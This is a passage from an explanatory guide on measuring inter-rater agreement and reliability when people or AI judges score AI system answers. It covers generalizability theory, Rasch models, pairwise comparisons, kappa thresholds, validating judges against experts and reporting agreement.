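A system's average score depends on which questions it answered and who rated the answers. Generalizability theory extends the intraclass correlation to several sources of variation at once. According to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the theory divides the variance in scores among sources such as raters, tasks and occasions, then projects how reliable other designs would be. This projection is called a decision study, or D-study.

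Suppose several AI systems answer the same questions in a pilot, and every rater scores every answer from 1 to 5. The variance not explained by differences between the systems' average scores breaks down as follows.

| Source | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Some questions get worse answers from every system | 0.30 |
| Answer | A system does unusually well or badly on a particular question | 0.20 |
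| Rater | Some raters are stricter | 0.05 |
| Remainder | Everything else, including lapses of attention | 0.45 |

The developer can now predict the standard error of a system's average score in the full study:

Squared standard error = (0.30 + 0.20) / questions + 0.05 / raters + 0.45 / (questions × raters)

Comparing two systems is easier if the same raters score both on the same questions, because hard questions and strict raters affect both systems equally. The squared standard error of the difference is then 2 × (0.20 / questions + 0.45 / (questions × raters)).

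| Design | Ratings per system | Standard error of one system's average | Standard error of the difference between two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, 2 raters | 100 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 50 questions, 4 raters | 200 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 100 questions, 2 raters | 200 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

If the developer can collect 200 ratings per system, the best balance between raters and questions depends on the goal. More raters help most when the system's average has to meet a fixed standard, because two raters who happen to be strict will be strict on every question. With only two raters, the standard error can't fall below 0.16, however many questions there are. More questions help most when comparing systems. Only more raters will make the scores for individual answers more dependable.

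These formulas assume that the remaining variation is independent from one rating to the next. That assumption fails if some raters consistently favor one system, and adding questions can't correct the problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) plans designs using the scores of nine AI judges and finds that each reliability target requires a minimum number of judges, however many questions are used. Adding a third judge also did more to stabilize the ranking than doubling the number of questions. Human raters may behave differently, so a pilot should estimate this favoritism separately.

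*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows that ignoring raters' habits can leave a study with too few raters per item. When the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one dataset of safety ratings and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset.

The balance also differs between human and AI raters, so results from a pilot with one don't transfer well to the other. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), two human raters scoring two essay tasks per student reached a reliability of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for two AI raters. Adding tasks increased reliability for both groups.

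### Separating strict raters from weak answers

When raters score different answers, a low average may mean that the answers were bad or that the raters were strict. The many-facet Rasch model estimates both at once, along with how hard it is to reach each category on the scale. For each pair of neighboring categories, it assumes that:

log odds of the higher category = answer quality − difficulty of the dimension − rater severity − threshold for that category

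Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.0, the dimension's difficulty is 0, and the threshold between a 4 and a 5 is 1.0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log odds are 0.5, so if this rater gives the answer a 4 or a 5, the chance that it is a 5 is 62%. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, the chance is 38%. Software estimates the values that best fit all the ratings, and each answer's adjusted score accounts for the severity of its raters.

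This works only if the raters' assignments overlap. If Rater A scores one system's answers and Rater B scores another's, no model can separate the raters' strictness from the systems' quality. The basic model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that none becomes stricter or more lenient over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) reviews extensions that relax these assumptions. These extensions have more parameters, and a small study may not have enough data to estimate them.

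*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the model to 15 trained raters' scores for news summaries from 19 sources, including AI models and human writers. In the raw averages, the best model trained on human feedback ranked behind two others. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above every other source, including the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw ranking was misleading because lenient raters had scored some models and harsh raters had scored others.

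That explanation is doubtful, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged, so a strict rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model to each source separately, after they couldn't estimate a version covering all the sources. Scores from separate fits aren't necessarily on the same scale, which could itself change the ranking. They rightly call the analysis a proof of concept.

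The estimates are more useful for finding raters who need attention. Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe, and Rater 10 also favored the middle of the scale. But severity is measured only relative to the other raters. Most of the 15 rarely gave low scores, while these three did so more often, perhaps because they noticed real faults. Project staff should read some of these three raters' low ratings before correcting for severity.

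Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used Rasch models to compare AI raters with people. Their data came from a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from the human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All nine rated comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. They applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but were mostly more reluctant than predicted on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide.

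The AI models' thresholds were also out of order for those three severe questions, although each step up the scale should require a more hateful comment than the last. Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.758 for violence, did not reflect this problem because raters can agree well while making little sensible use of the middle categories. Thresholds can also fall out of order when few comments belong in a category, and people had the same difficulty with the genocide question, which the collection's creators reduced to two categories. The study covers short comments, but checking the order of the thresholds is equally applicable to a five-point scale for long answers.

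Rasch models also estimate a panel's reliability, meaning how well its combined ratings distinguish the things it rates, but two panels can both be reliable without judging the same quality. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate models to the ratings that eight people and 17 AI judges gave the same 1,600 summaries. Reliability was 0.86 for the people and 0.95 for the AI judges. The two panels' quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37, compared with the roughly 0.90 expected if random error were the only difference between them.

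Dropping the smaller AI models raised the correlation only to 0.41, but also dropping the five crowd workers, which left three experts, raised it to 0.69. The crowd workers therefore account for much of the gap, even though the full human panel looked reliable.

### Rescaling ratings with written reasons

Two raters may notice the same omission, but one may label it minor and the other major. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, tried to correct for this using the raters' explanations. Crowd workers judged whether answers to questions about news articles were complete or were missing minor, major or all relevant information, and explained each choice. GPT-4 then turned each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100, following written rules for deducting points. Researchers can write those rules after the rating is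 finished, once they have seen which faults the raters mention.

Three experts rescored 145 of the judgments by the same rules. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points on average, about as much as the experts differed from one another. Replacing the four labels with 100, 70, 30 and 0 gave a difference of 10.1. But most of GPT-4's improvement over these fixed values didn't require reading each explanation. When Wadhwa and colleagues gave every judgment the average of GPT-4's scores for its label, the difference was 8.4.

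Rescaling didn't make the raters agree more. The average rank correlation between them was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. The correlation had little room to rise because the method didn't change the "complete" and "missing all" labels, which made up 85% of the total. Wadhwa and colleagues don't treat this as a failure, since they wanted to preserve real differences of opinion. For a developer, the method is more useful for adding detail to the middle of a scale than for improving low reliability.

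### Checking whether raters agree with themselves

Two raters can disagree because they apply different standards or because either one is inconsistent. To separate these causes, a project can have each rater label some answers a second time, perhaps two weeks later, mixed with new ones and not marked as repeats. Fifty repeats give only a rough estimate of a rater's self-agreement. If the rater gives the same label to 45 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%.

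Raters' consistency with themselves limits how closely they can agree with each other. If errors are independent, the correlation between two raters can't on average exceed the square root of the product of their self-correlations. With self-correlations of 0.81 and 0.49, that limit is 0.63. The same rule applies to exact agreement, so two raters who repeat 90% and 80% of their own labels can't be expected to match on more than 85% of answers. Raters who remember their earlier labels will look more consistent than they are, which makes the calculated limit too high.

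Comparing how often raters agree with themselves and with each other suggests how to improve reliability. If raters match their own earlier ratings on 85% of answers and each other's on 83%, they seem to share a standard but apply it inconsistently, so averaging more ratings would help more than a new codebook. Raters who match themselves on 97% of answers but each other on only 75% have stable but different standards, and need to discuss the definition.

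Few projects can make this comparison. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that existing benchmarks have no data on how consistent human raters are with themselves. That is slightly too strong as a general claim, since Bologna and colleagues ran a very small check of this kind.

Haldar and Hockenmaier instead measured the self-consistency of AI judges by running each of three models three times with identical instructions. When the models judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources, Krippendorff's alpha between runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. Turning off the randomness in a model's output makes its ratings repeatable, but accuracy was then slightly lower than in an average single run for all three models. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

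### Choosing the better of two answers

Raters can also skip the scale and pick the better of two answers to the same question. A strict rater and a lenient one may give the same answer a 3 and a 5 but both prefer it to another. Jahan and colleagues favor this approach for long answers partly because it is generally less demanding. Their 1.3 million preferences are an imperfect example, though, because nearly all come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In the dataset, a later comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it had a higher score, even if no voter compared the two.

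The Bradley–Terry model turns choices into scores by assuming that the log odds of preferring one answer over another equal the difference in quality between the two. A difference of 1 means raters choose the better answer 73% of the time. The model resembles the Rasch model without rater severity or thresholds, which cancel out when the same person judges both answers. To rank systems, the developer compares their answers to many questions and estimates one score per system. The two answers in each pair should appear in random order, in case raters favor whichever they read first.

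Comparing every pair among 20 systems takes 190 comparisons per question, so larger studies have to sample pairs. Pairwise choices also don't show whether either answer is acceptable. If two versions of the ibuprofen answer are equally dangerous, raters will still pick a winner, so harmlessness needs a separate label.

Choices are not always more stable than labels. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, AI judges were less self-consistent when choosing between chatbot conversations, with alphas of 0.27 to 0.56, than when labeling summaries. The two tasks used different material, so this doesn't show that the format caused the difference.

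Split-half reliability measures whether a different group of raters would produce much the same ranking:

1. Divide the raters at random into two equal groups.
2. Estimate the systems' scores separately from each group's choices.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores.
4. Repeat with many random divisions and average the correlations.
5. Apply the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2, because the full panel is twice the size of each group.

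If 20 raters compare 20 systems and the average correlation between halves is 0.60, the estimated reliability for the full panel is 2 × 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.75. If the choices were divided at random instead of the raters, the same people would be in both halves. Their personal preferences would influence both rankings, so the correlation would overstate how closely new raters' rankings would match.

Split-half reliability also needs a reasonable number of systems. With only three, two random rankings are identical one time in six, so the developer learns more from the share of raters who prefer each system in each pair. And if the raters in both halves favor longer answers, their rankings will match closely even when the longest answers aren't the best.

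## Setting a threshold and reporting agreement

After measuring agreement, the developer has to decide whether it is high enough to use the ratings. Many developers borrow a cut-off from another field, but the popular cut-offs come from work with different aims.

### Where the common cut-offs come from

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, divided kappa values into six bands and gave each a verbal label. The statistician Douglas Altman later changed some of the labels, and the University of York prints the two versions side by side.

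| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good |

Landis and Koch called their kappa bands "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 48% of 69 in New Orleans. The kappas were 0.21 and 0.30, both in the "fair" band. Researchers still use the bands for different material. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, applies them to agreement between two people and an AI system on 96 research papers.

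The cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.80 come from Krippendorff's work on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 to a 1980 remark that correlations between two coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below that level. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* summarizes Krippendorff's 2019 advice to reject data with an alpha below 0.667 and, in most cases, to treat data as reliable from 0.800 upward. It recommends a stricter cut-off if the results could endanger someone's life. By 2019, Krippendorff had described even 0.80 as a fairly low standard.

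### Why the bands don't fit other coefficients

In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) call it inappropriate to apply Landis and Koch's bands to AC1. The skewed table of 100 answers shows why. Its kappa of 0.37 is "fair", but its Randolph's kappa of 0.88 and AC1 of 0.93 would both be "almost perfect". Two raters who never read the answers and each called a random 95% of them harmless would also get "almost perfect" values on both measures.

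With Randolph's kappa, the exact agreement needed to reach a band also depends on the number of categories. "Substantial" agreement starts at about 81% on a two-category scale but 69% on a five-category one. Nobody has established separate bands for AC1, according to *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, which reports AC1 and a version of kappa together for that reason.

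The bands also don't account for the size of the study. *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, another of Gwet's handbook chapters, notes that a coefficient of 0.50 from two raters, two categories and ten items isn't significantly different from zero, though it counts as moderate on every common scale. The chapter's solution is to estimate the probability that the true value lies in each band, add up the probabilities from the top band downward until the total passes 95%, and use the band where that happens. For the kappa of 0.37 in the skewed table, there is about an 80% chance that the true value is above 0.20 and a 97% chance that it is above 0, so the verdict drops from "fair" to "slight".

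### Setting the threshold by the use

A developer comparing two systems needs a precise estimate of the difference between their average scores. In the earlier example with 100 questions and two raters, the standard error of that difference was 0.09 points, so the study could detect a gap of about 0.2 even if single ratings were unreliable. The threshold should be the smallest difference that would change the developer's decision. A gap much smaller than twice the standard error is too uncertain to base that decision on.

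Flagging harmful answers requires a limit on how many a rater may miss. Suppose Rater A calls 50 of 1,000 answers harmful, and Rater B calls 40 of those and 5 others harmful. Kappa is 0.83, which passes Krippendorff's cut-off and is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Yet if Rater B worked alone, one in five of the answers that Rater A calls harmful would get through, which is probably too many when the harm is serious.

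If the labels will train a filter, the pattern of the disagreements matters as much as their number. Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with known labels, added rater errors, and trained a classifier on 2,000 of them. When the errors were random, the classifier didn't reproduce most of them, and it was more accurate than its score on the flawed test labels, even at a low kappa. When the simulated raters overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too. Because the test labels contained the same mistake, its measured accuracy could be too high, even with a kappa above 0.8 if the true labels were hard to predict. The simulation had only one input feature and five labels, so the exact figures won't apply to long answers, but a developer should still check whether the raters' errors are systematic.

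Validating an AI judge takes two thresholds, because the experts have to agree well enough with each other before their ratings can serve as a standard for the judge.

### Judging an AI judge against experts who disagree

In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (October 2026), Dorm and Vesterbacka evaluated Redpine Science, their own company's service that lets AI systems search scientific papers. An AI agent answered 179 biomedical questions twice, once with web search alone and once with both web search and Redpine Science. Each question came with two to four claims that a good answer should make. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, marked each claim as stated, contradicted or not addressed. By its count, the answers stated 80.1% of the claims with Redpine Science and 70.2% without it.

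To check the judge, three experts with PhDs labeled both answers to 22 of the questions, which gave them 154 claims to mark. Dorm and Vesterbacka had decided beforehand to call a judge adequate only if the experts' alpha reached 0.80 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 on the three-way label. The experts reached 0.53 and 0.49. The upper ends of the confidence intervals were 0.65 and 0.59, both below the thresholds, so an unlucky sample is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Dorm and Vesterbacka therefore gave no verdict on whether the judge was adequate, rather than lowering the thresholds or replacing them with the word "moderate".

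They still compared the judge with the experts. The judge's average kappa with an expert was 0.59, compared with 0.48 between two experts, and it matched the majority of experts on 90% of the 144 claims that had a majority. They describe this as alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it.

That caution is right, because a judge can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other for two different reasons. One is that the experts make random mistakes. If each expert is right about 80% of yes/no claims, the judge is right about 95%, and all their errors are independent, two experts agree on 68% of claims. The judge agrees with each expert on 77%, because the judge is more accurate than they are.

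The other reason is that the experts have different standards. Suppose a strict expert accepts 50 of 100 claims as stated, a moderate expert accepts those and 20 more, and a lenient expert accepts those 70 and another 20. Pairs of experts agree on 73 claims on average. A judge who copies the moderate expert agrees with the three experts on 87 claims on average. The judge's agreement is higher only because the judge takes the middle position, so it isn't evidence that the middle position is correct.

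Dorm and Vesterbacka also used the alt-test, which compares each expert's labels with the judge's and with those of the other two experts. The judge passes the test for an expert if its labels match that expert's at least as closely as the other two experts' labels do, after the test adds a margin in the judge's favor. Sonnet 5 passed for all three experts, and so did a second AI judge. But the test gets easier as the experts disagree more, so Dorm and Vesterbacka don't treat the result as proof that the judge is adequate. These comparisons can show that a judge agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, but not that its labels are right.

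For a company comparing two search tools, it is more useful to know whether the experts' labels show the same gap as the judge's. On the 22 questions, the experts found a gain of 24.9 points from Redpine Science, but the gaps in this sample happened to be unusually large. Dorm and Vesterbacka corrected for this and estimated a gain of 15.5 points over all 179 questions, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0. The experts' labels therefore give some support to the direction of the gain, but the evidence for its size comes from the judge.

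### How pooling dimensions inflates agreement

An overall agreement figure can hide low agreement on individual dimensions. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five experts rated 30 answers from ChatInvent, an AI assistant that AstraZeneca's chemists use, on four dimensions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.54 when the ratings from all four dimensions were pooled. Calculated separately, it was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevancy, structural clarity and scope adherence (whether the assistant kept to its intended role). The four separate values average about 0.3.

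Pooling raises kappa because it gives raters credit for knowing that some dimensions get higher scores than others. In an extreme case, two raters respond at random to two yes/no questions about each of 100 answers. Each says yes 90% of the time to the first question and 10% of the time to the second.

| Ratings | Exact agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
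| Second question | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Both pooled | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Half of the pooled ratings are yes and half are no, so chance agreement falls to 0.50 while exact agreement stays the same. Kappa therefore rises to a level labeled "substantial", even though the two raters can't tell one answer from another.

Granqvist and colleagues explain that pooling has this effect and advise readers to look at each dimension separately. The low values also seem to have different causes. On scope adherence, one expert marked a single answer as below target and another marked 13 of the 30, so they clearly read the definition differently. On relevancy and structural clarity, the majority gave no answer the lowest score. Granqvist and colleagues attribute the low kappas there to this imbalance, not to disagreement. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a sample that includes bad answers.

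Pooled scores can also make a small change look bigger. After Granqvist and colleagues gave their AI judge examples of the experts' ratings, its alignment with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86. They measured alignment on ten answers with four scores each, giving half credit for a one-step difference. The improvement amounts to five fewer steps of disagreement across 40 scores.

### Choosing a coefficient after seeing the results

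A researcher can reasonably defend reporting any of the several coefficients calculated for the skewed table. The same choice arises with real data. In the study by Wongpakaran and colleagues, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for schizoid personality disorder, so their agreement was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1.

*A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which tested a Norwegian register of tonsil operations, calculated both kappa and AC1 and applied the same verbal bands to them. Where the two differed, the researchers relied on AC1 and the observed agreement because skew lowers kappa. But AC1 is normally higher than kappa when ratings are skewed, so this rule nearly always leads to the more favourable verdict.

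Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more measures, which should support the same conclusion. These measures often disagree when ratings are skewed, so the researcher needs to decide beforehand which one counts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) is a good example of this procedure. For a test in which seven AI models classified 186 claims, it set a threshold before anyone saw the data and reported alpha as the primary measure and a weighted kappa as the secondary one. The threshold itself is less convincing. It was an alpha of 0.6, which is lower than Krippendorff's minimum, and it was described as "substantial agreement", although "substantial" comes from the bands for kappa.

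The plan should also state what will happen if agreement is too low. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends registering this in advance, and proposes that a kappa below 0.4 between AI models or prompts should lead to human review of the items or a redesign. The 0.4 threshold is as arbitrary as any other, but deciding the response in advance makes it harder to explain away poor agreement.

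### A minimum report

*Counting on Consensus* cites a review of 591 language datasets that found inconsistent quality control, and other work showing that many papers report kappa without taking account of skew, sample size or the raters' expertise. A short report can cover all of these. For each dimension, it should give:

- **The scheme:** the categories, the codebook, and any categories merged for the analysis.
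- **The raters:** how many there were, their qualifications and training, and whether they worked independently.
- **The answers:** how many the raters shared, and how the researcher selected them.
- **The cross-table:** the count in every cell, for each pair of raters.
- **Agreement:** exact agreement, and agreement on each category.
- **One coefficient named in advance:** with its weights, if it has any.
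- **Intervals:** for every figure that supports a decision, with the method used to calculate them.

Raters' training is worth reporting because it can raise agreement in ways that nobody else can reproduce. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that thorough but undocumented training gives deceptively high agreement, as does choosing raters who know each other well.

For the skewed table, with some invented details about the raters and answers, the report could read:

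> Two pharmacists independently labeled 100 answers as harmless or harmful, using the attached codebook after one hour of training on other answers. The answers came from 100 different questions, drawn at random from the system's normal use. Both pharmacists called 92 answers harmless and 2 harmful. Each also called 3 answers harmful that the other called harmless. Exact agreement was 94% (95% confidence interval 88% to 97%, Wilson method). Agreement was 0.97 on "harmless" and 0.40 on "harmful" (approximate interval 0.12 to 0.77). Cohen's kappa, the coefficient named in the protocol, was 0.37 (large-sample interval −0.03 to 0.77). The protocol required agreement of at least 0.80 on "harmful" before one pharmacist could label answers alone. Agreement was lower, so two pharmacists will label every answer, and a third will review any answer that either of them calls harmful.

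The paragraph doesn't rate the agreement with a word such as "substantial", because the reader can see what the pharmacists agreed on and what will happen next. With more than two categories, the counts need a table.

### What to do when agreement is low

The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. If raters read a definition differently, as ChatInvent's experts did with scope adherence, the developer should revise the codebook and have raters apply the new version to new answers. Ratings made under the old version don't count toward the new agreement figure, and any the project still needs must be redone. The report should give the agreement from both rounds so that readers can tell how many attempts it took.

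Sometimes agreement is low on only part of the material. In the Redpine evaluation, the experts' alpha was 0.75 on sepsis but 0.23 on neuroimmunology and 0.20 on immunology. The immunology figure covers only 16 claims and may be mostly noise. Still, it would make sense to reread the neuroimmunology claims before rewriting instructions that seem to work for sepsis.

Adding raters helps when the errors are random. If the Redpine experts' alpha of 0.53 was due only to independent mistakes, the Spearman–Brown formula would put the reliability of their combined ratings at about 0.77 for three experts and 0.82 for four. If the experts applied different standards, a fourth expert would make the average more stable but would not settle which standard is right.

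A developer can drop a dimension if no decision depends on it, or if raters still can't agree on it after a revision. The report should name the dropped dimension and give its agreement figures, because otherwise readers will think the project successfully measured everything it tried to. Harmlessness can rarely be dropped, even when raters agree poorly on it.

Qualified raters who have understood the codebook and read the answer carefully sometimes still disagree, as the three psychiatrists did, with their different clinical priorities. In such cases, publishing the number of raters who chose each category for each answer is more honest than forcing a single label. A cautious developer could then block any answer that even one psychiatrist considered unsafe, while a researcher could study the split cases. But publishing these counts would be the wrong response to the ibuprofen answer, where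 the raters disagreed about a fact that one of them could have looked up.
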